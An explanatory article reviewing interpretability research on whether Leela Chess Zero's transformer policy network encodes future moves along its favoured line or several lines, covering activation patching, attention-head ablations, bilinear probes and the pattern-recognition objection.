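# Does Leela Chess Zero's policy network look ahead along one line of play or several?

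## What is Leela's policy network, and what would looking ahead along one line or several mean?

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source chess engine developed by volunteers. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a re-creation of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Leela has been near the top of computer chess for years. It lost the Season 28 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship to Stockfish, which scored 57.5 out of 100 points (Chessdom, *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time*). The next season, Reckless played Stockfish in the final instead (Chessdom, *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*).

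Leela has two parts, a neural network and a search program. The network takes a chess position and returns a policy, which is a probability for every legal move, and a value, which is an estimate of the game's result. The search program uses these outputs to explore possible continuations before the engine plays. Even without the search program, the network plays well, using a single pass through its layers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports signs that the network nonetheless encodes moves it would play later and uses them to pick the current one. This evidence concerns the line of play the network ends up choosing. Does the network also look ahead along lines it rejects, and compare them with the one it prefers?

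### The search program, and why researchers take it away

The search goes by the name of Monte Carlo tree search, and Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* sets it out as a loop. The program keeps a tree that starts from the position on the board and branches at every legal move. In each round it follows one move after another until it arrives at a position that the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position once. The program then carries the value back along the path, and for each move on the path it updates two numbers: N, the count of visits so far, and Q, the average value of everything found beyond that move. At each branching the program follows the move with the highest

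Q + c · P · √N_total / (1 + N)

where P is the policy's probability for the move, N_total is the number of visits to the position before the move, and c is a constant that sets how widely the search explores. A move earns visits by turning out well, or by having a high P while few visits have gone to it. When the rounds are over, the engine plays the move with the most visits. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, add that the value changes sign at every step back up the tree, because a good result for one player is a bad one for the other.

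An engine of this kind looks ahead along many lines and compares them because programmers wrote a search program to do so. Since that behavior is already understood, Jenner and colleagues leave the search program out and study the policy network, the part of Leela that turns a position into a probability for every legal move. Nobody programmed the network to look ahead, so if future moves play a role in its single pass, that must be a result of training.

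A halfway option is to run the value network on the position after each legal move and play the move with the best result. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) estimates that on puzzles this is typically about 150 Elo points (the unit of chess ratings) stronger than following the policy. However, an outside program supplies the first step of look-ahead. The policy network is cleaner to test because it works without that step.

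The policy network also plays well enough on its own that it is worth asking whether it looks ahead. Jenner and colleagues cite an account on the chess site Lichess that uses only a slightly smaller Leela policy network and has reached ratings above 2600 in fast games, well below the best humans but far above most amateurs. Sandmann and colleagues ran the network from the 2024 study on Lichess, with some randomness in the opening moves, and it reached lower ratings of 2099 in blitz and 2237 in the slower rapid games. The same network solved 88.6% of 10,000 puzzles, finding every one of the player's moves in each.

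### Fifteen layers, sixty-four squares

Most of the studies use a network with the file name T82-768x15x24h. It is a transformer, like today's language models, but its tokens are the 64 squares of the board instead of pieces of text. The "768x15x24h" means that the network carries a vector of 768 numbers for each square from layer to layer (the residual stream) and has 15 layers with 24 attention heads each. Jenner and colleagues count 109 million parameters, while Sandmann and colleagues give about 95 million for the same network.

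Attention heads move information between squares. For each square, a head computes how much to take from every square on the board, so one head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights in a given position, and the 360 heads together have about 1.5 million. Any square can draw on any other, whereas in most language models a word can draw only on the words before it. Leela's older networks were convolutional, so each square exchanged information only with its neighbours at each step. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) points out that information about a piece on h8 needed at least seven steps to reach a1. In the transformer, a single layer can carry it. The pass has no loops, so whatever the network computes about later moves has to fit into fifteen layers.

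The input for each square records which piece stands there, along with facts such as castling rights, always from the point of view of the player to move. It also includes a fixed list of the squares that some piece could reach from that square in one move, so the input already contains some of the geometry of chess. A module called smolgen compresses the whole board into a short summary and uses it to adjust the attention weights, so that heads can behave differently in open and blocked positions.

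The end of the network, the policy head, matters most for what follows. It computes two vectors for every square, one for the square's role as a source (a piece leaves it) and one for its role as a target (a piece lands on it). The score of a move from square s to square t is the dot product of the two:

score(s → t) = source(s) · target(t)

This gives a 64 × 64 table of scores. The head removes illegal moves and turns the remaining scores into probabilities with a softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Pawn promotions need extra processing that isn't relevant to the question.

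So the score of a move depends only on the final activations at two squares. Information the network has computed about a later rook move can affect the score of a knight move only if it has reached the knight's current square or target square by the last layer. This led Jenner and colleagues to guess that information about future moves might also be stored at the squares those moves involve, which gives experimenters 64 places to look. It also means that two candidate moves with no square in common get their scores from different activations. This is relevant to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which traces separate computations for separate moves in BT4, a newer Leela network.

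### What the network learns from

The policy network learns to predict the search. For every position in a training game, the search leaves behind a count of visits to each legal move. Dividing the counts by their total gives fractions that add up to one, and training pushes the network's probabilities towards those fractions. With n(a) for the fraction of visits that went to move a and p(a) for the network's probability, training reduces the cross-entropy

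−Σ n(a) log p(a)

which is smallest when p equals n for every move. Suppose a search makes 600 visits, about the number per move in a 2024 Leela training run that Monroe and colleagues used. If 480 go to one move, 90 to another and 30 to a third, the target is 80%, 15% and 5%. The 2024 study's network learned from searches that an earlier network had guided, not from searches of its own, but Jenner and colleagues regard the two objectives as similar.

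The network therefore has to reproduce, in one pass, the result of following hundreds of continuations. That is a reason to expect training to build in some look-ahead, perhaps even a comparison of lines if fifteen layers are enough for one. But it doesn't prove it, because training rewards the right fractions however the network produces them, and a large enough stock of learned patterns might be sufficient. The target also gives the losing moves a share. A network that puts 15% on a move may have learned only that moves of this type attract visits, so the 15% is not evidence that it has encoded what would come next.

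Leela's usual input contains the current position and the seven before it. Many of the experiments need a copy of a position with one small change, such as an extra pawn, and a changed position has no real history. Jenner and colleagues tried leaving the history blank, repeating the current position, and making up a legal sequence. The output barely changed in most cases but changed a great deal in some, for reasons they could not identify. They then fine-tuned the network, that is, trained it a little further, until it behaved the same with or without past positions. The fine-tuned network is as strong as the original, and the attention heads they had already examined seemed to keep their functions, although they call this observation anecdotal. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, also uses the fine-tuned version. Sandmann and colleagues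 mostly use the original, with histories from the games the puzzles came from.

### Moves, lines and look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues illustrate their work with a short puzzle. White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving the rook from d4 to h4.

In this research, a *move* is one turn by one player, which chess players call a ply. The puzzle therefore has three moves, although a chess player would call it a mate in two. White makes the 1st and 3rd, and Black makes the 2nd. The *target square* of a move is the square where the piece lands, so the three target squares are g6, g6 again, and h4. A *line* is any sequence of moves by both players from the current position, and the *principal variation* is the line in which both sides play their best. The puzzles come from Lichess, which records the principal variation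 for each one.

A *candidate move* is a legal first move that the network could seriously consider. The *favoured line* begins with the move to which the network gives the highest final probability, and a *rejected line* begins with a candidate move that it does not choose. The favoured line is the principal variation in the knight puzzle, where the network finds the winning move, but the two differ when the network gets a puzzle wrong.

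Knight to g6 gives up a knight, but the later rook move justifies it. Look-ahead would mean that the rook move already plays a part in the network's first run, while the knight still stands on its original square. An experimenter can easily find out what the network would do on the 3rd move by playing the first two moves on the board and running the network on the new position, but that is a second run with a different input.

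In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Filan asked for a working definition of look-ahead. Jenner answered that the network has to represent which moves it is likely to make a little way into the future and use that to decide on its present move. These must be specific moves, such as this rook to that square, rather than a general leaning towards attack. Jenner said that the group would ideally have found "some clear search tree" but had to settle for something much broader. *Search* is a stronger notion, in which the network looks ahead along several lines and compares their outcomes to choose a move. Jenner and colleagues reserve the word for that case and list it among the things they did not test.

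### How to look inside

Some of the experiments interfere with the network and measure how the probability of a move changes, and the others only read its activations.

Researchers usually measure an intervention's effect on a move by the reduction in the move's *log odds*. If a move has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log odds are the natural logarithm of that. A move at 50% has odds of 1 and log odds of 0. If an intervention lowers its log odds by 1.88, the average that Jenner and colleagues measured in one of their main experiments, the odds become e^−1.88 ≈ 0.153, and the probability becomes 0.153/1.153, or about 13%. The same reduction takes a move from 90% to 58%, and from 10% to under 2%. The measure is useful because equal reductions represent effects of equal strength, whatever the move's initial probability. A negative reduction means that the move became more likely.

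*Activation patching* uses two positions, the original and a *corrupted position* that differs from it in a small way. The experimenter runs the network on both and stores the activations. The experimenter then runs the network on the original position again, but replaces the activation at one square in one layer with its value from the corrupted run and lets the remaining layers run as usual. If the log odds of the best move drop sharply, that square at that layer held information the move depended on. Repeating this for every square and layer maps where the important information is.

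Patching results depend on the choice of corrupted position. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues generate a few hundred variants by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving some other piece to an empty square. They keep those in which Leela's probability for the formerly best move falls below 10%, while the log odds that a far weaker network of 390,000 parameters gives that move fall by no more than 0.2. They discard variants that make the position clearly better for the player to move, and from the rest they choose the one that changes the weak network's output least. This is meant to find a change that matters for a subtle reason. However, patching reveals only information that differs between the two positions, so if the altered pawn or piece has no bearing on some line, patching cannot show whether Leela encodes that line.

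*Zero ablation* is a cruder method in which the experimenter sets an activation or an attention weight to zero and again measures the change in log odds. Its advantage is that it can test a specific route, because zeroing one attention weight stops one head from carrying information from one particular square to another. As a control, the experimenter zeroes other weights and checks that the effect is smaller.

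A *probe* is a small separate model that takes the network's activations as input, without changing them, and learns to predict some fact, such as the target square of the 3rd move. The experimenter trains it on some of the puzzles and tests it on the rest. High accuracy suggests that the activations contain the fact in a simple form. But the probe could also have computed the fact itself, so Jenner and colleagues train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights and compare the results. Even then, a probe cannot show that the network uses what the probe finds. In the interview, Jenner said that the probing result alone would be suggestive but hard to interpret, whereas the interventions show cause and effect but it takes an argument to connect them with future moves.

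### Four hypotheses

Suppose a position has two serious candidate moves, A and B, and the network finally prefers A. Suppose also that the third moves on the two lines, A3 and B3, land on different squares. What might the network be computing internally?

The network may do *no look-ahead*. It would then play A because the arrangement of pieces resembles training positions in which the search often visited moves like A. In the knight puzzle, a knight and a rook within reach of the enemy king might be enough to suggest the sacrifice, even if the network doesn't represent the rook landing on h4.

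The network may encode future moves on the *favoured line only*. It could do this without first choosing a line if it worked backwards. One of the two algorithms that Jenner sketched for Filan starts from an attractive future move, such as a checkmate, and then finds the present move that prepares it, without needing a continuation for B.

The network may encode future moves on *several lines* without weighing how those lines turn out. It would then represent both A3 and B3, and each would support the 1st move of its own line.

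The network may instead encode *several lines and compare them*, which is search. In Jenner's other sketch, the network does this by taking different moves it could make, working out good follow-ups for each, and using those to evaluate the moves. Jenner told Filan that the 2024 experiments do not distinguish between the two sketches.

The hypotheses predict different results for the same experiments. In the table, "disturbing" a square means patching it or cutting the attention that leads out of it.

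| Hypothesis | What a probe can read | Disturbing the target square of A3 | Disturbing the target square of B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | Only as much about A3 and B3 as patterns on the board give away | A falls only if the square belongs to a pattern that favours A | B falls only if the square belongs to a pattern that favours B |
| Favoured line only | A3 but not B3 | A falls sharply | No special effect on B |
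| Several lines | A3 and B3 | A falls sharply; the other moves keep their proportions | B falls sharply; the other moves keep their proportions |
| Several lines, compared | A3 and B3, and how well each line ends | A falls; B may gain more than its proportional share | B falls; A may gain more than its proportional share |

Proportions matter because the softmax makes the probabilities add up to one. When one move loses probability, the others gain it, whether or not the network has compared the moves. Suppose A has 60%, B has 30% and all other moves together have 10%, and an intervention on A's line lowers A to 20%. If nothing else has changed, B and the other moves share the remaining 80% in the same three-to-one ratio as before, so B rises to 60%. B has doubled and become the top move, but this could happen even if the network contained no information about B's line. If B had instead risen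 to 75% and the other moves had fallen to 5%, that would need explaining, because the damage to A's line would have changed B's score relative to moves unrelated to either line.

That test is strict, perhaps too strict. A network could evaluate each line separately and use the result to score the line's first move, with the softmax then comparing the scores. The proportions would not change, even though the network would be choosing between lines by their outcomes. To detect this, an experimenter has to change how B's line ends while leaving B itself as playable as before. If B overtakes A when B's line ends in checkmate and falls when it ends in the loss of a queen, then the choice depends on outcomes. A fall in B when B3 is disturbed does not show this, since it is equally compatible with the network following several lines without ever comparing them.

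The answer may differ between positions and between layers. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they chose difficult puzzles because simple judgement is likely to fail on them. Within a single pass, the network could represent a rejected line in its middle layers but no longer in its last, so a probe on the last layer would miss it.

The hypotheses about rejected lines are also harder to test, because an experimenter has to know which move to look for. When the network solves a puzzle, the principal variation supplies A3, but no such record exists for B. Jenner and colleagues remark that look-ahead along some other line would be hard to demonstrate without knowing which line it was, and they kept only puzzles that the network solves.

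## What does the network encode along its favoured line?

Jenner and colleagues looked for encodings of future moves in puzzles that the network solves, where the favoured line is the principal variation. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles of at least three moves, in which only one move at a time keeps the player's advantage. They screened these with Leela's policy network and Little Demon 2, the small network also used in selecting corrupted positions.

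### Hard puzzles and subtle alterations

A puzzle stayed in the dataset if it was hard for the small network, Little Demon 2, but not for Leela. Little Demon 2 had to give each of the player's moves in the principal variation a probability of at most 10%, and Leela had to give each of them at least 50%. Little Demon 2 also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the opponent probably had only one sensible reply. With two good replies, the correct 3rd move could depend on which one the opponent chose. About 22,500 puzzles met all these conditions, or 2.5% of the original number. Most of the others were excluded because Little Demon 2 could solve them.

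Jenner and colleagues set the thresholds after looking at a few puzzles and did not adjust them in response to later results. But they decided to filter the puzzles because the effects were noisy and often small when they first tried ordinary tactics puzzles. The results became cleaner as soon as they discarded every puzzle a small network could solve. Their averages therefore describe positions where look-ahead should be unusually useful, and are a poor guide to ordinary positions.

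Other accounts of the dataset differ slightly. Cruz's *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* reuses it but gives stricter thresholds of 5% for the player's first move and 70% for the reply. Sandmann and colleagues reapplied the criteria and found 23,601 puzzles.

The rules for choosing corrupted positions are meant to exclude crude alterations. For example, adding an enemy pawn that attacks the best move's target square fails the test because Little Demon 2 is strong enough to respond to it, so its log odds for the move fall. Moving the opponent's queen to a square where the player can capture it makes some other move very good without making the original one worse. To exclude such cases, Jenner and colleagues discard any alteration that raises the difference between Leela's win and loss probabilities by more than 0.1. In the knight puzzle, the alteration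 is on h6.

The results depended heavily on the choice of alteration. When Jenner and colleagues patched in activations from a random other puzzle, many parts of the network seemed important, so the method didn't single out any particular part. They got more useful results by altering positions by hand, and then used the small network to automate the alterations.

### Patching the squares of future moves

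With 15 layers and 64 squares, there are 960 places to patch in each puzzle. In the knight puzzle, the square where patching has the largest effect changes with the layer. In an early layer, it is h6, the altered square. In the middle layers, h4 becomes important, where the rook will land on the 3rd move. In the late layers, the largest effect comes from patching g6, where the knight lands on the 1st move.

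The architecture explains the beginning and end of this sequence. The two positions differ only on h6 at the input, so any early difference between the two runs must be there. At the end, the policy head uses the knight's current square and g6 to score the knight move. But the architecture doesn't require h4 to matter in between. The input for h4 is the same in both runs, so if replacing its activations in a middle layer hurts the knight move, earlier layers must have carried some effect of the change on h6 over to h4, and later layers must depend on it.

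The same thing happens across the dataset. In layer 10, patching the 3rd move's target square lowers the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 ± 0.04 on average. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the target squares of the 1st and 3rd moves. These maxima average only 0.55, which would take a move from 50% to about 37%. This comparison is demanding because it uses the strongest of the other squares in each puzzle, chosen after the effects were measured. If the 3rd move's target square were merely one of several busy squares, its average effect should not be more than three times as large.

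The squares that future moves *start* from matter much less than their target squares, and Jenner and colleagues do not know why. The first move's starting square also matters much less, even though the policy head uses that move's starting and target squares in the same way. To check whether starting squares matter only in some positions, Cruz divided a large set of three-move puzzles by which starting squares coincided with other squares in the line. Patching produced much the same pattern in every subgroup. Most later experiments therefore look only at target squares.

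### A route from the 3rd move to the 1st

Information stored on h4 can affect the knight move only if an attention head carries it to one of that move's squares. To find such a head, Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the 360 heads in turn. L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had a much larger average effect than any other.

Every attention weight connects two squares, a *query* square that receives information and a *key* square that supplies it. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of L12H12's 4,096 weights has the 1st move's target as its query and the 3rd move's target as its key. If the largest weight fell on a random pair, this would happen in about one puzzle in 4,000. In the knight puzzle, such a weight would carry information from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues describe this as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one.

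A large weight could still be unimportant, so they set only this one, out of about 1.5 million attention weights, to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. Jenner told Filan (2024) that completely disabling another head, chosen at random, also did very little.

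The timing also fits the idea that a head in layer 12 transfers the information. Patching shows that the 3rd move's target square matters most around layers 10 and 11, and that the 1st move's target square dominates after layer 12. Judging by the figures, however, cutting this connection has an effect of less than 1.5 in the large majority of puzzles. In those puzzles, the network may use other routes, or its choice may not depend on the 3rd move. Jenner and colleagues expect that other heads also carry information back.

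### What a piece would do on its future square

To evaluate whether a rook on h4 is worth a knight, the network would need to represent what the rook does there. Jenner and colleagues looked for this in heads whose attention follows the way a piece moves. In a "knight head", each square exchanges information mainly with squares a knight's move away. They inspected attention patterns in random positions and identified 78 such heads out of 360 (22 knight, 27 bishop and 29 rook), spread fairly evenly over the layers. There seem to be at most a handful of queen heads, perhaps because the network can combine rook and bishop heads. The researchers left out kings, which rarely make the first move in these puzzles, and pawns, which capture differently from how they move.

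The experiment tests whether these heads work out the consequences of the 3rd move, so it uses only puzzles whose principal variation continues beyond that move. If the 3rd move is a rook move, the experiment zeroes every attention weight in all the rook heads that carries information out of the rook's future square. It keeps only the weight that leads to the square the rook comes from, so that the network can still represent the move itself. In the knight puzzle, which is too short for the actual test, this would leave the connection from h4 to d4 and cut the ones through which a rook on h4 could affect the enemy king.

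In 60% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. This is a far higher share than for L12H12, but the intervention is also far larger. For a rook move, it removes 63 weights in each of 29 heads throughout the network, or 1,827 in all. The two percentages therefore don't show which mechanism matters more.

The controls are more informative. Little happened when the researchers cut connections out of the same square in heads for other piece types, or out of a random square in the right heads. So the damage depends on the combination of the square where a piece will land and the type of that piece. If the future square mattered only because of what is on it now, there would be no obvious reason for rook heads to matter before a rook move and bishop heads before a bishop move. Jenner and colleagues add that the piece-movement heads probably also have many simpler functions,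 such as registering which pieces attack each other in the current position.

### Reading the 3rd move with a probe

Patching and ablation show that a square matters, but not what information it holds. To find out whether the activations identify the 3rd move, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe modelled on the attention head L12H12. An attention head computes its weights by comparing the activations of two squares, and L12H12 often gives a large weight to the pair of squares that are the targets of the 1st and 3rd moves. A probe that makes a similar comparison should therefore be able to pick out the 3rd move's target.

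Let h(y) be the vector of 768 activations on square y after some layer, and let t1 and t3 be the target squares of the 1st and 3rd moves. The probe takes t1 from the network's own output and gives every square y a probability of being t3:

Pr(t3 = y | t1) = softmax over y of [ (U h(y)) · (V h(t1)) + c ]

U and V are matrices that training has to find, and c is a learned bias. Each matrix turns 768 numbers into 32, the dot product compares the two short vectors, and the softmax turns the 64 results into probabilities. This type of probe is called *bilinear* because, apart from the bias, the score is linear in each of the two activation vectors when the other stays fixed. A similar probe then finds s3, the square the piece comes from:

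Pr(s3 = y | t3) = softmax over y of [ (U′ h(y)) · (V′ h(t3)) + c′ ]

This second probe receives the true t3 during training, but in the test it uses the square that the first probe predicts. Each layer has its own pair of probes, trained on 70% of the puzzles and tested on the other 30%. The settings made hardly any difference. The two matrices for finding t3 contain about 49,000 numbers, far fewer than the network's 109 million parameters.

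The probe's accuracy mostly rises from layer to layer and peaks after layer 12, where it finds the 3rd move's target square in 92% of the test puzzles. The same type of probe reaches only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights. Jenner and colleagues describe the 92% as the accuracy for the whole 3rd move, but the layer-by-layer results behind it are for the target square.

A blind guess among 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time, so 15% is well above chance. A random network can reach it because it still passes on some information about where the pieces stand. The trained network's accuracy above 15% must come from what training has added to the activations. Still, a random network is a fairly weak baseline. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a stricter one for a different network, which draws its chess moves as images. It reports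 that this network's activations predict the next two moves better than a description of the board does, even when the description includes the true first move.

The puzzle filter also raises the Leela probe's accuracy. It keeps only puzzles where the reply before the 3rd move is fairly obvious and Leela would then play the 3rd move with at least 50% probability. Without those conditions, no probe could reach 92%, however much the network encoded. The figure therefore applies to positions with one clear line and does not measure how often Leela represents its next move in general.

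No experiment joins the probe to the interventions, either. Such an experiment might use the probe to find the direction in the activations that represents rook to h4, remove it, and test whether the network becomes less likely to choose the knight move. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction often harms the network's play, but that other changes of similar size do just as much harm. The group also had no result in which adding a direction made the network choose a different move. The case for look-ahead rests on agreement between separate experiments. The square that matters when patched is also the one the probe identifies, and L12H12 connects that square to the current move.

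### The same experiments on the value network

The first version of Jenner and colleagues' 2024 study, released in June, covered only the policy network. The NeurIPS version adds results for the value network, which shares all fifteen layers with the policy network and differs only in its final part, the value head. This head reduces each square's 768 numbers to 32, joins the results from all 64 squares into one vector, and computes the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. Jenner and colleagues repeated the interventions and measured the log odds of a win instead of the log odds of the correct move.

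The results were similar. The target square of the 3rd move again stood out, and interfering with L12H12 lowered the log odds of a win by 0.49. The one new finding was that L14H3, a head in layer 14, matters a great deal to the value head. Because the two networks share their layers, these results are not an independent confirmation. They do suggest that the intervention did more than make the knight move harder to select, since there is no clear reason why that alone would change the estimated result of the game. The estimate falls when information about the 3rd move is missing, as it should if the line through that move is why the position is winning.

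### Where the effects are weak or absent

In most of the dataset's puzzles, as in the knight puzzle, the opponent's reply captures the piece that has just moved, so it lands on the same square as the player's 1st move. The share of such puzzles rises from 47% in the original Lichess set to 83% after filtering, presumably because the small network has trouble finding sacrifices.

Jenner and colleagues therefore ran every experiment separately on the two groups. When the 1st and 2nd moves land on different squares, the effects are generally much weaker, but most follow the same pattern. The exception is L12H12. In this group, cutting its connection from the 3rd move's target to the 1st move's has less effect than cutting all its other connections, which reverses the main result. Patching the head's whole output also has less effect in these positions, where it may be doing something else. The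 headline figures thus come mostly from sacrifices that the opponent accepts, and they give much less support to the idea that L12H12 links the 1st and 3rd moves in other kinds of tactics.

Even within the filtered dataset, the effects vary widely. Jenner told Filan that when there is an effect, it is often large. A small intervention can cut the probability of the network's preferred move from 50% or 60% to about 10%, and sometimes well below that. But some puzzles show practically no effect. The group examined a number of these by hand and could usually find a reason, though Jenner conceded that such explanations perhaps shouldn't convince readers, and called the inconsistency one of the main grounds for scepticism.

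Jenner and colleagues have the impression, which they did not test by measurement, that these mechanisms are much less common in random positions than in selected puzzles. In the conversation with Filan, Jenner guessed that some look-ahead always happens, because a mechanism is probably hard to switch off completely, but that simpler cues often determine the move without it. If so, an ablation would leave the output unchanged even though the network represented the future move. The experiments cannot distinguish this from the simpler possibility that the network did not look ahead in those positions.

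### A notation for longer lines

The difference between the two groups of puzzles suggested to Cruz that averages over the whole dataset hide several kinds of behaviour. He sorts puzzles by the pattern of their target squares. The first square a piece lands on is 1, and each new square gets the next number. The knight puzzle, whose moves land on g6, g6 and h4, belongs to set 112, and a puzzle whose three moves all land on different squares belongs to set 123.

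The notation works the same way for longer lines. In 11223, the player moves to a square and the opponent captures there. The player then moves to a second square, the opponent captures there too, and the player's next move goes to a third square. An M in front of the digits marks a line that leads to checkmate, and an N marks one that does not, so the knight puzzle is also in M112. Unlike Jenner and colleagues, Cruz separates lines by length, so a five-move puzzle of the type 11234 no longer counts as 112.

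He uses the 2024 dataset for three-move and five-move lines. Seven-move puzzles are rare, so to collect 2,200 of them he had to relax the filter, letting the small network give the first move a probability of up to 20% and dropping the condition on how obvious the opponent's reply is. He analyses only sets with more than 50 puzzles.

The table gives the main results for six of the sets. The third column compares the effect of patching the target square of the line's last move with the same effect in the other sets of the same length.

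| Set | What happens on the board | Effect of patching the last move's square | Heads with a clear effect when patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that has just moved; the 3rd move goes elsewhere | Strong | L12H12 |
| 123 | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate | None |
| 122 | The 3rd move captures the piece that the opponent has just moved | Weak | None |
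| 11223 | As in 112, then the same again: the opponent captures and the 5th move goes elsewhere | Strong | L12H12, L13H3 |
| 11234 | As in 112, then the 4th and 5th moves land on two new squares | Moderate | L12H12, L12H17, L13H3 |
| 11233 | As in 112, then the 5th move captures the piece that the opponent has just moved | Weak | L12H12, L13H3 |

The three-move and five-move sets follow the same order. A player's future move matters most when the opponent has just captured on the square the player last moved to, and least when it captures the piece the opponent has just moved. Cruz infers that the network handles the 3rd, 5th and 7th moves with similar mechanisms, which respond to the pattern of squares rather than to how far ahead the move is.

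The rule summarizes the data well, but Cruz formulated it from the same puzzles that illustrate it, and it has exceptions. Patching the 3rd move's square has about the same effect in 11223, 12223 and 12334, although the rule predicts three different strengths. For the 7th move, the strong and moderate cases are hard to tell apart.

### How far along the line

On most five-move sets, patching the 5th move's target square noticeably affects the 1st move's log odds. The effect is clearest in set 11223 and barely visible in set 11233. In seven-move puzzles, patching the 7th move's target square usually has a small effect.

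Cruz finds a similar decline with the probes. In 1123456 puzzles, where each of the player's later moves has its own square, probe accuracy falls steadily the further ahead the predicted move is. For the 7th move, accuracy is low, only slightly better than on a random network. Cruz concludes that the 7th move is near the limit of how far the network can look ahead.

He summarises the network as processing information "up to seven moves ahead", but the evidence for the 7th move is thin. That move is also only six turns after the one the network is about to choose, which he counts as the 1st. The evidence for the 5th move is considerably better, because both methods detect it and its effect on the choice is substantial in some sets. The results for the 7th move aren't strictly comparable with the rest, because they come from the dataset with the looser filter. If that filter admits easier 1st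 moves, look-ahead would matter less, and if it admits less predictable replies, the later moves would be harder for a probe to find.

Accuracy generally rises through the layers and then drops sharply in the last one. Cruz suggests this is probably because the policy and value heads no longer use future moves at that stage, so the final activations relate more to the current move.

### The opponent's moves

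A line alternates between the two players, but almost all the effects so far concern the player's own moves. Jenner and colleagues found that patching the squares of the 2nd move has little effect. The first two target squares are often the same, which might hide an effect, but the 2nd move's target did not stand out even in puzzles where the two squares differ. Cutting L12H12's connection from the 3rd move's target to the 2nd's had even less effect than cutting its connection to the 1st's. Cruz finds the same pattern in longer lines, where a distinct square for the 2nd or 4th move has little direct effect in any set.

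In puzzles of the type 12345, where all five moves land on different squares, Cruz's probes, by contrast, find both the player's and the opponent's moves with high accuracy, which generally peaks at layer 13. Oddly, the opponent's 4th move is harder to read than the player's 5th. The probes also do notably better on a random network for the first two moves than for the later ones, so part of their success with the 2nd move may come from the arrangement of the pieces.

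Jenner and colleagues offer two possible reasons why disturbing the network's encoding of the opponent's reply makes so little difference. First, the filter selects puzzles with an obvious reply, so there may be little to work out. Second, losing track of the opponent's *best* reply shouldn't make the player's move look worse. For example, if the network failed to register that a pawn can take the knight on g6, moving the knight there would be no less attractive.

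The method may also be responsible, since an alteration can ruin the player's attack without affecting the opponent's reply. The activations for the reply would then be much the same in both runs, and exchanging them would have little effect. Cruz suspects that the network uses the information indirectly, in ways that patching doesn't capture. During the original project, Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that seems to attend to the opponent's likely moves, but they did not study it systematically or publish the observation.

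There is evidence that the network both represents and uses the player's 3rd move, and in many sets the 5th, but for the opponent's moves there is good evidence only that a probe can read them. So the network could be following a complete line of alternating moves, or linking the player's own moves and treating the opponent's replies largely as given.

### Different heads for different lines

L12H12 has a broader but also more selective role than its discovery suggested. In five-move puzzles of the type 11223, Cruz found that it carries information from the 5th move's target square directly to the 1st move's, as well as to the 3rd move's. In a few seven-move sets, including 1123456, it plays a small part in connecting the 7th move to the 1st. If a line contains the favourable pattern more than once, the later occurrence often takes precedence.

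The head does much less in other sets. It doesn't carry information from the 3rd move to the 1st in 122 puzzles, where the 3rd move is a recapture. In 123 puzzles, no single head has a strong effect. Two heads in layer 11, L11H10 and L11H13, matter more in puzzles where all three moves land on one square, but cutting their connections between the relevant squares has little effect, so their function remains unclear. Some longer sets don't fit the general pattern at all. In 1234567 puzzles, for example, L12H12 appears to move information between squares that Cruz could not identify.

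A second head, L12H17, has little influence in three-move puzzles but takes over part of L12H12's role in longer lines. In several five-move sets that begin with a capture of the piece that has just moved, it carries information from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's and does almost nothing else. When the 5th move returns to the square of the 1st, as in 11231, the network depends on L12H17 more than on L12H12. L13H3 plays a similar but smaller part in some other five-move sets.

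The two main heads also differ in the endings they respond to. Cruz divided the 112 puzzles into those that end in checkmate and those that don't, and found that cutting L12H12's connection from the 3rd move to the 1st did much more damage in the mating puzzles. The same contrast appears in five-move lines. L12H17, by contrast, is more active in lines that win another way, for example by gaining material.

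The network therefore has several channels through which future moves affect the current one. Which of them matters depends on where the captures fall and whether the line ends in mate, so a result about L12H12 in mating puzzles may not hold for a quieter line, even one of the same length. For this reason, Cruz excluded checkmates when he later tested positions with two competing first moves.

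## Could pattern recognition produce the same results?

Experienced chess players often play a sacrifice like knight to g6 without calculating, because they have seen the same mate many times. Leela's network may do something similar. It uses information about the rook's later move to h4 to choose the knight move, but it may simply have learned that h4 matters in such positions. A pseudonymous author on the forum LessWrong, p.b., raised this objection in comments on Jenner's post about the 2024 study, and then in *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024).

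### A pattern that contains a future move

In p.b.'s account, the network first learns a rough rule that knight to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers the king's escape square, g8, and a rook or queen is ready to reach the h-file. Because the rule sometimes fails, further training adds exceptions. The sacrifice doesn't work if Black has a bishop on d2, which can drop back to h6 and block the check, or a knight on g2, which guards h4. The result is a *multi-move pattern*, a detailed set of conditions on the current position, some of which concern squares that pieces will need later.

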